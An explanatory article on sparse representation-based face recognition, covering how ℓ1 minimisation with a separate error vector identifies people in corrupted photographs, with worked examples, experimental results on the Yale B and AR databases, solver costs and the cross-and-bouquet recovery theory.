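# Sparse representation of corrupted inputs and the detection of outliers

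## Sparse codes, corrupted inputs and outliers

Sparse representation describes a signal, such as a photograph or a sound recording, as a combination of a few patterns drawn from a much larger set. The set is called a dictionary, and each pattern is called an atom. Statisticians, geophysicists and signal-processing engineers developed versions of the idea largely independently. Face recognition became one of its best-known applications in 2009, when Wright, Yang and colleagues used photographs of known people as the dictionary and looked for the few that combine to form a new photograph (*Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*).

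Part of the method's appeal was that it could handle damaged images. If sunglasses hide the eyes or a faulty sensor scrambles some pixels, a separate error term can absorb the bad pixels while the rest of the image still identifies the person. The method also offers a way to detect that a photograph shows nobody in the dictionary, because such an image should be hard to build from the atoms.

### An image as a sum of other images

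A greyscale photograph is a grid of brightness values. Stacking the grid's columns gives a vector y with one entry per pixel. The Extended Yale Face Database B, a standard collection for research on lighting, has a few dozen photographs of each of 38 people. *Discrimination on the Grassmann Manifold* (2014), a theoretical paper on classifiers, uses a version of the database in its experiments where every image has 32,256 pixels, so each photograph is a point in a space of 32,256 dimensions.

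Almost all of the space of possible images contains nothing recognisable. *Learning Linear and Independent Structures*, a chapter of an open textbook, illustrates this with television static, where any frame could in principle show a natural image, but a viewer could watch for a thousand years without seeing one. Photographs of one face occupy a far smaller region than natural images do, and sparse methods depend on that region having a simple shape.

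To make a dictionary, write each training photograph of each known person as a column of numbers and set the columns side by side in a matrix A. The columns for person 1 form a block A₁, those for person 2 a block A₂, and so on. Building a new image from the dictionary means finding a vector x of coefficients such that

y = Ax

Each entry of x is the weight, possibly negative, of one training photograph in the mixture. Suppose there are 38 people with 30 training photographs each, which makes 1,140 atoms. If y shows person 7, and that person's photographs are enough to reproduce it, then x needs at most 30 nonzero entries, under 3 per cent of the total. An x that is mostly zeros is a sparse code. The positions of its nonzero entries also indicate who the person is. Sparse representation-based classification (SRC) is based on this, and chooses the class whose part of the code best reconstructs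 the input.

An algorithm can also learn the atoms from data. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) traces this approach to 1996, when the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field adjusted a dictionary until it could rebuild small patches of natural images from few atoms, and interpretable structures emerged. A typical setting uses patches of 10 × 10 pixels, 256 atoms and more than 100,000 training patches. The algorithm has to limit the size of the atoms. Otherwise it could make the atoms ever larger and the coefficients ever smaller, and the penalty on the coefficients would lose its effect. Learned atoms have no class labels, so a code over them shows which patterns are present but doesn't identify the input's class.

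### Why photographs of one face nearly add up

A new photograph of a person need not be a weighted sum of old ones, but when only the lighting changes there is a physical reason to expect it, because light is additive. If the head and camera are fixed and the camera records brightness proportionally, the image under two lamps is the sum of the images under each lamp alone. The images of a face under all possible distant lighting therefore form a cone, meaning that adding two of them or brightening one gives another image in the set. The important property of this cone for a dictionary is how many dimensions it takes up.

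The theory begins with a Lambertian surface, a perfectly matte one that looks equally bright from every direction. The brightness of a point is its reflectance times the cosine of the angle between the light and the surface normal (the line perpendicular to the surface), or zero where the surface faces away from the light. Without that cut-off at zero, three images under independent light directions would be enough to produce all the others. The cut-off makes the exact number much larger, but Basri and Jacobs showed that the images of a convex Lambertian object lie close to a subspace (a flat region through the origin) of only nine dimensions. A matte surface gathers light from a whole hemisphere of directions, which smooths out fine detail in the lighting and leaves only its broad pattern. *Nine Points of Light*, a paper on acquiring such subspaces for face recognition, traces the number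 nine to the spherical harmonics, the wave patterns of a sphere, that describe this broad pattern. Nine harmonics have degree below three, with one of degree zero, three of degree one and five of degree two.

Real faces are neither convex nor perfectly matte. A nose casts a shadow on a cheek, and eyes and damp skin produce highlights. Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2011), in *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition*, tested how well the theory holds for real faces. They took the Extended Yale B images with less extreme lighting and computed the singular values of each person's set, which measure how much of the variation lies along each successive direction. Most of the variation lay along the first few directions. When they removed shadows and highlights with a robust method before computing the singular values, the values fell off faster and only the first nine were significant, as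 the theory predicts.

*Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009) introduced the robust method, which splits a matrix of images into a low-rank part and a sparse part with few nonzero entries. In two example faces from the Yale data, the sparse part contained the highlights in the eyes, the shadows around the nose and the patches where the camera had saturated.

A second collection, the AR database, gives weaker support. It holds photographs with varying expression and lighting, some with sunglasses or scarves. Using 14 images per person without these coverings, Wright and colleagues again found few dimensions, between six and nine after robust fitting. But they did not attribute this to the physics of matte surfaces, because the AR photographers repeated the same conditions on different occasions, which by itself makes one person's images alike.

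Shi and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same database. They stacked the images of everyone in it into one matrix, found a long tail of sizeable singular values, and inferred that the linear model does not hold. Wright and colleagues replied that the model applies to the images of a single person. A matrix of many people also reflects how faces differ from one another, so it can have many dimensions even if each person's images have few. The test images also included occlusions and may not have been aligned to the pixel, and both problems are known to disrupt the low-dimensional structure. The reply is convincing about the test, since the pooled matrix cannot show whether the model holds for each person. The practical concern remains, however, because a working system has to handle whatever photographs it receives.

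Cast shadows and highlights can change brightness by a large amount, but only in limited regions of the face, so an error term with few nonzero entries can represent them, as it can a moderate occlusion such as sunglasses. Pose and misalignment instead cause errors along every contour of the face. If a face shifts sideways by a few pixels, the eyelid falls where the dictionary has skin, and a weighted sum of unshifted photographs can only blend what is already at each position, not move the edge. The 2009 method therefore assumes that training and test images are well aligned. It also assumes that there are enough training images of each person to cover the lighting. This second assumption fails with a single passport photograph per person, but Wright and colleagues argue that it can hold for access control, where an operator can photograph each employee under many lamps.

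### Three measures of size

Even when a sparse code exists, something has to pick it out from the other ways of building the same image. The usual approach is to choose the smallest x that does the job, and the outcome depends on what "smallest" means. Three measures are in common use:

- The ℓ0 measure counts the nonzero entries of x. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling x leaves the count unchanged.)
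- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squares.

For the vector (3, 0, −4, 0) they give 2, 7 and 5.

Sparsity is defined by ℓ0, but minimising ℓ0 directly is infeasible at any realistic scale. With 1,140 atoms there are more than 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 30 of them. The problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm that works for every dictionary, and Mairal and colleagues put the limit for exact solution at roughly 30 variables. Minimising ℓ1 is a convex problem, so it has no false minima in which an algorithm can get stuck, and standard methods solve it at large scale. Geophysicists used the ℓ1 norm to find sparse solutions in the 1970s, and it spread in the 1990s as the Lasso in statistics and basis pursuit in signal processing.

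### Why ℓ1 gives zeros and ℓ2 does not

The smallest useful example has one pixel of brightness 2 and two atoms, with brightness 1 and 2 at that pixel. Then y = Ax becomes x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, whose solutions form a line in the plane.

| Solution (x₁, x₂) | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |

The point on the line with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 1), which uses one atom, while the point with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), which uses both.

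Minimizing the ℓ1 norm tends to give sparse solutions because of the shape of its level sets, which is easiest to see in two dimensions. Points of equal ℓ1 norm form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and points of equal ℓ2 norm form a circle. Suppose a small diamond centered at the origin grows until it first touches the line of solutions. Unless the line is parallel to a side, the diamond touches it at a corner, where one coordinate is zero. A growing circle first touches the line at the point nearest the origin, which lies on an axis only if the line is perpendicular to that axis. In higher dimensions the diamond becomes a solid with many corners and edges, and some coordinates are zero at all of them.

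Mairal and colleagues explain the same effect by projection. They move every point outside the diamond to the nearest point of the diamond. Whole regions of the plane land on the corners, but only the points along a single line land on the midpoint of a side. With a disc, every outside point moves straight towards the centre, so it lands on an axis only if it was there to begin with.

A single coefficient shows the difference between ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties. Suppose its best-fitting value without a penalty is β > 0, and the penalty has strength λ. The ℓ1 penalty pulls the coefficient towards zero with constant force, so it subtracts λ from β and stops at zero. The squared ℓ2 penalty pulls in proportion to the coefficient's size, so the result is β/(1 + λ), which is never zero. With λ = 1, a coefficient of 3 becomes 2 under ℓ1 and 1.5 under ℓ2, while a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0 under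 ℓ1 and 0.25 under ℓ2.

The ℓ1 solution is not necessarily the sparsest one. For a general dictionary, there is no fixed relation between a code's ℓ1 norm and its number of nonzeros, and Mairal and colleagues show a case in which a stronger ℓ1 penalty gives a denser code. The ℓ1 solution is also the sparsest under certain conditions on the dictionary and on how sparse the true code is.

### Putting the damage in its own vector

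Corruption enters the model as a second unknown:

y = Ax + e

The error vector e has one entry per pixel, which is zero if the pixel is uncorrupted. The 2009 method looks for the x and e that minimize the total ℓ1 norm, ‖x‖₁ + ‖e‖₁, while reproducing y exactly.

Measuring e by its ℓ1 norm protects the answer from gross errors. Suppose the only atom is a flat grey patch, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the image is (10, 10, 10, 10, 100), a patch of brightness 10 with one ruined pixel. Least squares, which minimises the ℓ2 norm of the error, sets the coefficient to the average, 28. The error is then (−18, −18, −18, −18, 72), so all five pixels look wrong. Minimising the ℓ1 norm instead sets the coefficient to the median, 10, and gives the error (0, 0, 0, 0, 90), which recovers the patch and identifies the bad pixel. The results differ because least squares squares each error. An error of 90 adds 8,100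 to the total, so least squares shrinks it even though this introduces errors in the four good pixels.

But if three of the five pixels are corrupted in the same way, the median takes the corrupted value. A method's breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted entries beyond which it stops working. When every pixel has a little Gaussian noise, least squares is optimal and so a better choice than ℓ1, as Wright and colleagues point out in the same tutorial that defends ℓ1 for faces.

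The system y = Ax has 32,256 equations, one per pixel, and only 1,140 unknowns, one per atom, so most images have no exact solution. Adding e introduces another 32,256 unknowns, which gives every image infinitely many exact solutions. Even a photograph of a teapot fits exactly if x is zero and e is the whole image. Since every image fits exactly, only the size and pattern of x and e can provide information about the input.

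### Corrupted pixels and outliers

This equation underlies two tasks, representing corrupted inputs and detecting outliers. Corruption is any gross change to some of an image's pixels, and occlusion is corruption that covers a connected region, as a scarf does. An outlier is a whole input that belongs to none of the known classes or does not fit the rest of the data. Statisticians often call a single bad measurement an outlier, but here a damaged pixel counts as corruption.

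Recognizing a person in a corrupted image assumes that the dictionary contains photographs of that person. A correct solution puts the weight in x on those photographs and assigns the corruption, such as a scarf over the face, to e. The method outputs a name, and its typical mistake is naming the wrong person.

Outlier detection drops the assumption that the face belongs to someone in the dictionary. When it belongs to a stranger, the solver still returns a code x and an error e, typically by combining small contributions from many people and leaving the remainder to e. The system should reject the face, and the characteristic mistake is to identify the stranger as someone in the dictionary. To reject strangers, the system needs a measure that reliably differs between them and known people. Candidates include the size of the error, how widely the code is spread across the classes, and how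 poorly the best single class reconstructs the image.

A face recognition method that tolerates enough corruption to identify a colleague wearing a scarf can also mistake a photograph of a stranger for a badly damaged photograph of a colleague. Making the method strict enough to reject every stranger is likely to make it reject the colleague in the scarf too.

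## Recognising faces with randomly corrupted pixels

The simplest test of the method corrupts randomly chosen pixels, as a faulty sensor might, in photographs of people in the dictionary. It therefore measures only whether the method still identifies the right person, not whether it detects strangers.

Older classifiers compare a new photograph with one candidate at a time. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the closest training photograph. A nearest-subspace classifier fits the new photograph with a weighted sum of each person's training photographs in turn, and chooses the person with the smallest misfit. *Regularized Robust Coding for Face Recognition* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) points out that neither is robust to occlusion when it works on the whole face. Both usually measure misfit by squared distance, which a few corrupted pixels can dominate.

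Wright and colleagues first described SRC in a January 2008 technical report, a year before the journal version. SRC fits the photographs of all the known people at once.

### The algorithm step by step

1. Form the matrix A from the training photographs, grouped by person.
2. Divide each column by its length, so that every atom has an ℓ2 norm of 1.
3. Add one atom per pixel. Each of these extra atoms is an image with a 1 at its own pixel and 0 everywhere else. Together they form the identity matrix I, and their coefficients are the entries of e.
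4. Find the x and e that minimise ‖x‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ subject to y = Ax + e.
5. For each class i, keep only that class's coefficients xᵢ and compute the class residual, rᵢ = ‖y − e − Aᵢxᵢ‖₂.
6. Output the class with the smallest residual.

Step 2 is necessary because the ℓ1 norm depends on the size of the coefficients. If one training photograph were twice as bright as another, it would need only half the coefficient to produce the same image, and the minimisation would favour it for a reason unrelated to the person's identity.

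Since e = y − Ax, step 4 minimises ‖x‖₁ + ‖y − Ax‖₁. Adding an atom for every pixel is therefore equivalent to measuring the misfit by its ℓ1 norm, as Yang and colleagues observe.

The solution uses the photographs, even though the pixel atoms can build any image by themselves, because the photographs can build a face with a much smaller sum of absolute coefficients. For example, an evenly bright atom of length 1 with 8,064 pixels, the size of a 96 × 84 image, has entries of 1/√8064, or about 0.011. Using this atom with a coefficient of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while building the same image from single pixels adds 8,064 × 0.011, or about 90. Real photographs are less even, so the difference is smaller, but it is still large. A single corrupted pixel takes only one entry of e, whereas a combination of faces that produced one bright dot and nothing else would need many large coefficients, if it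 existed.

Step 5 uses the class residual instead of simply choosing the person with the largest coefficient in x. Noise and imperfections in the model leave small nonzero coefficients on several people, as *High-Dimensional Data Analysis with Low-Dimensional Models* (Wright and Ma, 2020) shows with a corrupted face coded over 700 photographs of 100 people. The evidence for the right person may also be spread over several of that person's photographs, none of which has the largest coefficient, so the class residual adds up that evidence.

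Because y − e equals Ax exactly, the residual rᵢ is the length of what all the other classes contribute to the reconstruction. The class with the smallest residual is therefore the one whose removal would leave the least of the reconstruction. The residuals don't measure the size of e, so if e accounts for almost all of a photograph, every class can have a tiny residual. This does no harm as long as every input shows a known person.

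### A worked example with six pixels

Take two classes with one training image each, a₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Changing pixel 5 of a₁ from 0 to 6 gives the input y = (1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 0). Leaving the atoms unnormalised simplifies the arithmetic. Both have norm 2, so normalising them would only double the coefficients.

Least squares over both atoms gives the equations 4x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 and 2x₁ + 4x₂ = 8. The coefficients on the left are the inner products of the atoms with each other, and the values on the right are their inner products with y. The solution is x = (0, 2). The class 1 part of the solution is zero, at a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3 from y, while the class 2 part, 2a₂, is at a distance of √24 ≈ 4.9. The smaller distance gives class 2, which is wrong. Only a₂ is bright at pixel 5, where y has the value 6, and squaring the errors makes this pixel dominate the fit.

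For ℓ1 minimisation, the total to compare is ‖x‖₁ + ‖e‖₁:

| x | e | ‖x‖₁ | ‖e‖₁ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 1, −1, −1, 4, −2) | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 5, −1) | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0) | 1 | 6 | 7 |

By this measure the least-squares answer is worse than using no atoms at all. The best row is x = (1, 0), with all the damage in e, and no solution outside the table does better. If x₂ rises from 0 to a small amount t, the error at pixel 5 falls by t, but ‖x‖₁ grows by t and new errors of t appear at pixels 3, 4 and 6, so the total rises by 3t. If x₁ also falls by t, pixels 3 and 4 stay correct but pixels 1 and 2 go wrong, and the total rises by 2t. The other small changes raise it too. Because the problem is convex, a solution with a lower total than all nearby solutions has the lowest total overall.

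With e removed, the input is exactly a₁, so the residual is 0 for class 1 and 2 for class 2. If step 5 had compared y itself with each class's reconstruction, the residuals would have been nearly equal, at 6 and 6.3, because the corrupted pixel would have added to both.

ℓ1 minimisation gives x = (1, 0) whatever the size of the error in pixel 5, so a value of 6,000 gives the same result as 60. Least squares gives the right class when pixel 5 is between 0 and 2, a tie at 2, and the wrong class above 2.

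If pixel 5 is 1 instead of 6 and pixel 6 is also 1, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Its errors add up to only 2, a third of what they were, but the method can no longer identify the class. The solution x = (1, 0) puts the errors at pixels 5 and 6, while x = (0, 1) puts them at pixels 1 and 2, and in both cases the coefficients and errors add up to 3. Every mixture of these two solutions gives the same total, including (½, ½), where both class residuals are 1. The class returned therefore depends on where the solver stops. A better algorithm would not help, because the input could equally be a₁ with its last two pixels corrupted or a₂ with its first two corrupted.

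ℓ1 minimisation can tolerate two damaged pixels. Changing pixels 1 and 5 of a₁ to 6 gives (6, 1, 1, 1, 6, 0). The errors now add up to 11, but ℓ1 minimisation still finds x = (1, 0) because the damage doesn't resemble the difference between the two classes. In a photograph with thousands of pixels, random values are very unlikely to resemble the difference between two people's faces, so random corruption is relatively mild.

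### Clean images of 120 pixels

The 2009 paper also tested the method on uncorrupted photographs without an error vector, so the code x can be judged separately. A random half of the 2,414 photographs in the Extended Yale B database served as the dictionary and the other half as the test. Shrinking every photograph from 192 × 168 pixels to 12 × 10 left only 120 values to be matched by 1,207 coefficients. Many codes reproduce such an image exactly, and the algorithm chose the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. It identified 92.1 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

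For one photograph of the first person, the two largest coefficients both fell on training photographs of that person. The code with the smallest ℓ2 norm for the same photograph spread its weight over many people, and its smallest residual was for a different person. One photograph is weak evidence about the two norms in general, and researchers later disputed whether classification needs sparse codes.

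Wright and colleagues also tested features, the numbers that a system computes from an image before classifying it. Designers of face recognition systems had put much work into good features, such as Eigenfaces, the main directions of variation in a collection of faces. With sparse coding, shrunken images and random projections (randomly weighted sums of all the pixels) did as well as Eigenfaces if the system used enough features.

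The choice of features matters when images are corrupted. A random projection mixes every pixel into every feature, so a single corrupted pixel affects them all and the error is no longer sparse. Wright and colleagues stressed in their 2011 tutorial that random projections into fewer dimensions cannot make recognition more robust. To correct corruption, the algorithm has to work on the original pixels or on a shrunken image that keeps neighbouring pixels together.

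### Corrupting up to 90 per cent of the pixels

The main experiment used the Extended Yale B photographs, divided by lighting. The dictionary held 717 photographs from subsets 1 and 2, where the lighting is normal to moderate, or about 19 per person. According to Ma (2014), in *Pursuit of Low-dimensional Structures in High-dimensional (Visual) Data*, the test set was the 453 photographs of subset 3, where the lighting is more extreme. The images measured 96 × 84 pixels. In each test photograph, a fraction of the pixels, at random positions, was replaced with random values. The algorithm had no information about which pixels had been replaced.

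| Pixels corrupted | Recognition rate | Wrong, out of 453 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 60% | 99.3% | 3 |
| 70% | 90.7% | 42 |
| 80% | 37.5% | 283 |
| 90% | 7.1% | 421 |

SRC makes no mistakes until more than half of the pixels are random, and at 60 per cent it gets three photographs wrong. Its accuracy drops sharply between 70 and 80 per cent. At 90 per cent it still does somewhat better than guessing, which would be right for one photograph in 38.

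The 2009 paper compared SRC with older methods, including nearest-neighbour classifiers on several kinds of features and a nearest-subspace classifier. With half of the pixels corrupted, none of the older methods recognised more than 73 per cent of the photographs. Least-squares methods that use the whole dictionary also fail at much lower levels of corruption than SRC on these data.

The method still works with 70 per cent of the pixels corrupted, whereas the median in a one-atom model fails once half of the pixels agree on a wrong value. This is partly because random errors do not agree with each other. Some pixels are too bright and others too dark, so their effects on the coefficients partly cancel. The other reason is that face images all lie close together in the space of possible images.

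The conditions were favourable, with only 38 people, all photographed from the front and aligned, and many lightings for each. Without corruption the task is easy, and plain least squares also scores 100 per cent. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of corruption, but the table shows only how much random damage the method can undo when everything else is in order, and does not predict the recognition rate of a deployed system. Random damage also leaves some clean pixels in every part of the face, whereas a scarf covers the whole area around the mouth, and the method tolerates much less corruption of that kind.

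The result also depends on having many pixels. *Robust Face Recognition via Block Sparse Bayesian Learning* (2013) repeated the test with the same lighting subsets but shrank the images to 12 × 10 pixels. With half of the pixels corrupted, SRC recognised 46.37 per cent of the faces, compared with all of them at the larger size. The paper's own method, which treats related coefficients as blocks, recognised 67.25 per cent.

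The drop makes sense given the number of clean pixels. A 96 × 84 image with half of its pixels corrupted still has 4,032 clean ones, several times the number of coefficients in x, which is about 720. A 12 × 10 image with the same share corrupted has only 60, from which SRC must determine both the coefficients and which of the 120 pixels are clean. A corruption percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the image size, and the claim that SRC tolerates 60 or 70 per cent corruption holds only for images with enough pixels.

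### Methods that survive more corruption

The collapse at 80 per cent corruption comes from the ℓ1 norm, since other methods can identify faces with fewer clean pixels. *Robust and Low-Rank Representation for Fast Face Identification with Occlusions* (2016) used the same training and test subsets at 60 × 43 pixels. Its two best methods, RRC_L1 and F-IRNNLS, still recognised more than 80 per cent of faces with 90 per cent of the pixels corrupted, which left about 258 clean pixels in each photograph. SRC had scored 7.1 per cent at the same level of corruption in the 2009 test, with larger images.

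Yang and colleagues proposed regularized robust coding (RRC). They first examined the errors in a damaged face by computing the code of a clean photograph and subtracting the reconstruction from a damaged copy. Most of the errors were close to zero, but the damaged pixels produced a long tail of very large ones.

Least squares suits Gaussian errors, and minimising absolute errors suits errors with a Laplacian distribution, which has a heavier tail. The Laplacian curve fitted the measured errors better than the Gaussian, and Yang and colleagues use this to explain why SRC's error vector helps. But the measured errors had a heavier tail than either curve.

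Their remedy is to give each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on its current error eᵢ:

ω(eᵢ) = exp(μδ − μeᵢ²) / (1 + exp(μδ − μeᵢ²))

The parameter δ sets the squared error at which a pixel's weight falls to one half, and μ sets how sharply it falls. The two are chosen so that μδ is at least 8. With μδ = 8, a pixel with no error has a weight of 0.9997, and a pixel whose squared error is twice δ has a weight of 0.0003. The algorithm alternates between computing the code with the current weights and recomputing the weights from the new errors.

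Under ℓ1, a pixel that is wrong by 200 influences the solution as much as one that is wrong by 2, whereas with Yang and colleagues' weights, a pixel that is far off has almost no influence. When nine pixels in ten are bad, their influence under ℓ1 adds up, and removing it can recover the correct solution.

However, the problem is no longer convex, because the penalty levels off for large errors. The result can therefore depend on the first guess at the code. If that guess fits the corrupted pixels better than the clean ones, the method will give near-zero weight to the clean pixels instead of the corrupted ones. ℓ1 minimisation has a lower breakdown point here, but its result does not depend on the starting point.

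### What it costs to solve

SRC was slow in its early years. Wright and colleagues timed it in 2011 on photographs from the AR database at their full cropped size of 165 × 120 pixels. With five training photographs for each of 100 people, one test image took 259 seconds on average on a Mac Pro, and with eight it took 378 seconds. At 259 seconds each, the 800 photographs in their test would take more than two days. They described the code as simple and unoptimised, and it ran on a single processor core.

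Most of the computation comes from the pixel atoms. In the 259-second case the dictionary has 500 photographs, but the error vector adds 19,800 unknowns. *Nuclear Norm based Matrix Regression with Applications to Face Recognition with Occlusion* (2014) gives an empirical estimate that SRC's computation grows as n²(m + n)^1.3, where n is the number of pixels and m the number of training photographs. Without the pixel atoms the second factor would be m^1.3, so by this formula they multiply the computation for these AR images by more than a hundred.

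Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Fast ℓ1-Minimization Algorithms For Robust Face Recognition*, compared nine ways of solving the ℓ1 problem. The standard one, an interior-point method, solves a large system of linear equations at every step, and the work per step can grow with the cube of the number of unknowns. Another method, Homotopy, starts with a penalty so heavy that every coefficient is zero, then lowers it gradually so that coefficients become nonzero or return to zero one at a time. This is fast if the solution has few nonzero entries. But every corrupted pixel adds a nonzero entry to the error vector e, so an image with 60 per cent of its 1,200 pixels corrupted has about 720 nonzero entries in e alone, in addition to those in x.

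The solvers that Yang and colleagues favoured, called augmented Lagrangian methods, use the fact that half of the dictionary is just the identity matrix. In its basic form such a solver repeats three updates:

- It holds x fixed and updates e. This is a separate small problem for each pixel, and the answer is the pixel's current misfit shrunk towards zero by a fixed amount, with small misfits becoming exactly zero.
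- It holds e fixed and updates x, which now involves only the photographs.
- It updates a list of multipliers, one per pixel, that accumulate whatever mismatch remains between y and Ax + e. This pushes later rounds towards an exact match.

The first update takes almost no computation, so the thousands of pixel unknowns no longer dominate the running time. A second version solves the dual problem, an equivalent formulation with one unknown per pixel. Its computation per round grows only in proportion to the number of training photographs, which helps when a system has to recognise many people.

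Yang and colleagues tested the solvers on 249 people from the Multi-PIE database, with seven training photographs each, at 40 × 30 pixels. With 60 per cent of the pixels replaced by random values, the dual version reached 98 per cent recognition in 0.5 seconds, while the interior-point method took 4.2 seconds to reach the same rate. Given enough time, the interior-point method and Homotopy computed more accurate codes, but recognition doesn't require that accuracy because the right person can usually be identified well before the coefficients converge.

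Each of these photographs had only 480 clean pixels for 1,743 coefficients. Even if the clean pixels had been known, they would have given too few equations to determine x, so the preference for a small ℓ1 norm was essential for selecting a code. The comparison with the 259 seconds from 2011 is loose, since the AR images had more than sixteen times as many pixels and the computers differed.

Speed on artificial data was a poor guide to performance on real faces. Approximate message passing, an algorithm designed for dictionaries of random numbers, was the fastest solver on random matrices, but its error grew without limit on real faces. Photographs of faces are all much alike, which violates the algorithm's assumption of a random dictionary.

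A faster solver also makes it practical to relax the requirement that faces be aligned to the pixel. Yang and colleagues describe a procedure that searches for the shift, rotation and scaling of the test image that minimise ‖e‖₁, on the same principle that a correct match leaves few errors. It searches separately for each person in the dictionary, because fitting everyone at once could align the image partly to one person's face and partly to another's. Since each search uses only one person's photographs, x need not be sparse, so the procedure drops the penalty on x. The search is not convex, but from a reasonable starting position, such as the output of a face detector, it can proceed through a series of small convex problems.

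In the alignment test, the image was shifted 4 pixels sideways or rotated by 15 degrees, and a picture of a baboon covered a tenth of the face. The basic solver was fastest, taking 0.18 seconds for the shift and 0.13 for the rotation. The dual version, which had done best in the recognition test, took more than 5 seconds both times, because each small problem has 1,200 pixels but only 11 unknowns besides the errors. A system has to repeat the alignment for every person in its database. At 0.18 seconds each, 249 people would take about 45 seconds one after another, but the fits are independent and could run in parallel.

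## When ℓ1 minimisation recovers the right answer

SRC identified people from photographs in which 60 per cent of the pixels had been replaced, which the theory of the time gave no reason to expect. The known conditions under which ℓ1 minimisation finds a sparse solution do not hold for photographs of faces. John Wright and Yi Ma, two of SRC's inventors, then built a simplified model of a face dictionary and proved that the method works for it. Their theorem guarantees recovery of the exact code and the exact errors. Recognition needs less than this, because the class residuals can identify the right person even when the code is not exactly right.

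### Error correction without a sparse code

ℓ1 minimisation was used against gross errors before SRC. In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candes and Tao (2004) consider a sender who encodes n numbers x as a longer list of m numbers Ax, some of which arrive corrupted. The receiver has y = Ax + e, where e is the sparse vector of errors, and wants to recover x. Candes and Tao choose a matrix F with FA = 0 and apply it to y, which gives Fy = Fe. This removes x, so they can look for e by minimising ‖e‖₁ subject to Fe = Fy. They show that this is equivalent to minimising ‖y − Ax‖₁ over all x. Unlike SRC, their method puts no penalty on x, which need not be sparse.

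Their guarantee rests on a property called restricted isometry. F has it at level S, with constant δ, if every vector c with at most S nonzero entries satisfies

(1 − δ)‖c‖₂² ≤ ‖Fc‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖₂²

A small δ means that any S columns of F are almost perpendicular, so two different sparse vectors cannot produce similar results. If the constants are small enough, ℓ1 minimisation corrects every error with up to S nonzero entries, whatever their positions and values. For random Gaussian matrices with m = 4n, Candes and Tao proved this only for corruption of up to 0.036 per cent of the entries, which is fewer than three pixels in an image of 8,064. They called their bounds overly pessimistic, and in their experiments decoding succeeded up to about 34 per cent corruption with m = 4n and about 17 per cent with m = 2n.

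No method can correct arbitrary errors in half of the entries. An image that combines half of the pixels from one person's photograph with the other half from another's is equally far from both photographs, so nothing in it favours either person. SRC can correct random errors in more than 50 per cent of the entries only because such errors do not form a second face.

Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *The Limits of Error Correction with lp Decoding*, worked out how much this distinction matters for Candes and Tao's method when A is Gaussian and m is a large multiple of n. If the decoder moves from the true x to x + h, the entries of Ah look like m draws from a normal distribution. The move raises the absolute error at every clean entry, so it can reduce the total error only by lowering the error at corrupted entries. The largest 23.9 per cent of the draws, by absolute value, add up to half of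 the total, so an adversary who corrupts exactly those entries can make the total error of the wrong answer as small as that of the right one. For arbitrary errors, the limit on the share of corrupted entries is therefore 23.9 per cent. If the positions and signs of the errors do not depend on A, the move lowers the error at about half of the corrupted entries and raises it at the other half. These effects cancel, so the increase at the clean entries raises the total error, and the limit becomes 100 per cent.

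Wang and colleagues also studied penalties that sum the error magnitudes raised to a power p below 1, which are harder to minimise than ℓ1. They tolerate a larger fraction of arbitrarily corrupted entries than ℓ1 does, approaching 50 per cent as p approaches 0. But when the positions and signs of the errors are fixed and their magnitudes are the worst possible, the limit is only two thirds.

### Why the standard conditions fail for faces

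Neither result covers a face dictionary. A system that recognises many people may have more photographs than there are pixels in each one. A then usually has full rank, so the only F with FA = 0 is the zero matrix and Candes and Tao's method cannot be used. SRC avoids this problem because it looks for a sparse x as well as a sparse e. But the standard theory would apply to its enlarged dictionary [A I], which includes the pixel atoms, only if the columns were nearly perpendicular to each other.

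Photographs of faces, treated as vectors, are far from orthogonal to one another. Wright and Ma (2008), in *Dense Error Correction via ℓ1-Minimization*, took the Extended Yale B photographs at 96 × 84 pixels, scaled each to length 1, and found that the smallest inner product between any photograph and their normalised mean was 0.723. Two random directions in a space of 8,064 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.01. All the photographs fit inside a cap that covers less than 1.5 × 10⁻²²⁹ of the unit sphere.

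The figure of 0.723 implies that two photographs in the collection have an average inner product of at least 0.723², or about 0.52. An older guarantee, based on incoherence, covers codes with fewer than (1 + 1/M)/2 nonzero entries, where M is the largest inner product between two atoms. Since M is at least 0.52 here, it covers only codes that use a single photograph. Restricted isometry gives no better guarantee. If ten of these photographs are added with equal weights, the squared length of the sum is on average at least 5.7 times what it would be for perpendicular atoms. The constant δ is therefore at least 4.7, whereas Candes and Tao's theorem requires constants that add up to less than 1.

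The code x has a few nonzero entries, all or mostly positive, while the error e may have thousands, of either sign. Most theorems about sparse solutions, however, treat every entry as equally likely to be nonzero.

### The cross-and-bouquet model

Wright and Ma turned the awkward geometry into a model. The photographs are a tight bundle of vectors, the bouquet, and the pixel atoms with their negatives form a cross along the coordinate axes. Their Theorem 1 makes the following assumptions:

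- Every atom is the same mean vector μ plus its own independent Gaussian noise. The noise has variance ν²/m in each entry, so its length is about ν.
- The mean has length 1 and is spread over the pixels, with no entry larger than a constant divided by √m.
- The bouquet is tight: ν lies below a bound that depends on the ratio of atoms to pixels.
- The number of atoms n grows in proportion to the number of pixels m. Any ratio is allowed, including more atoms than pixels.
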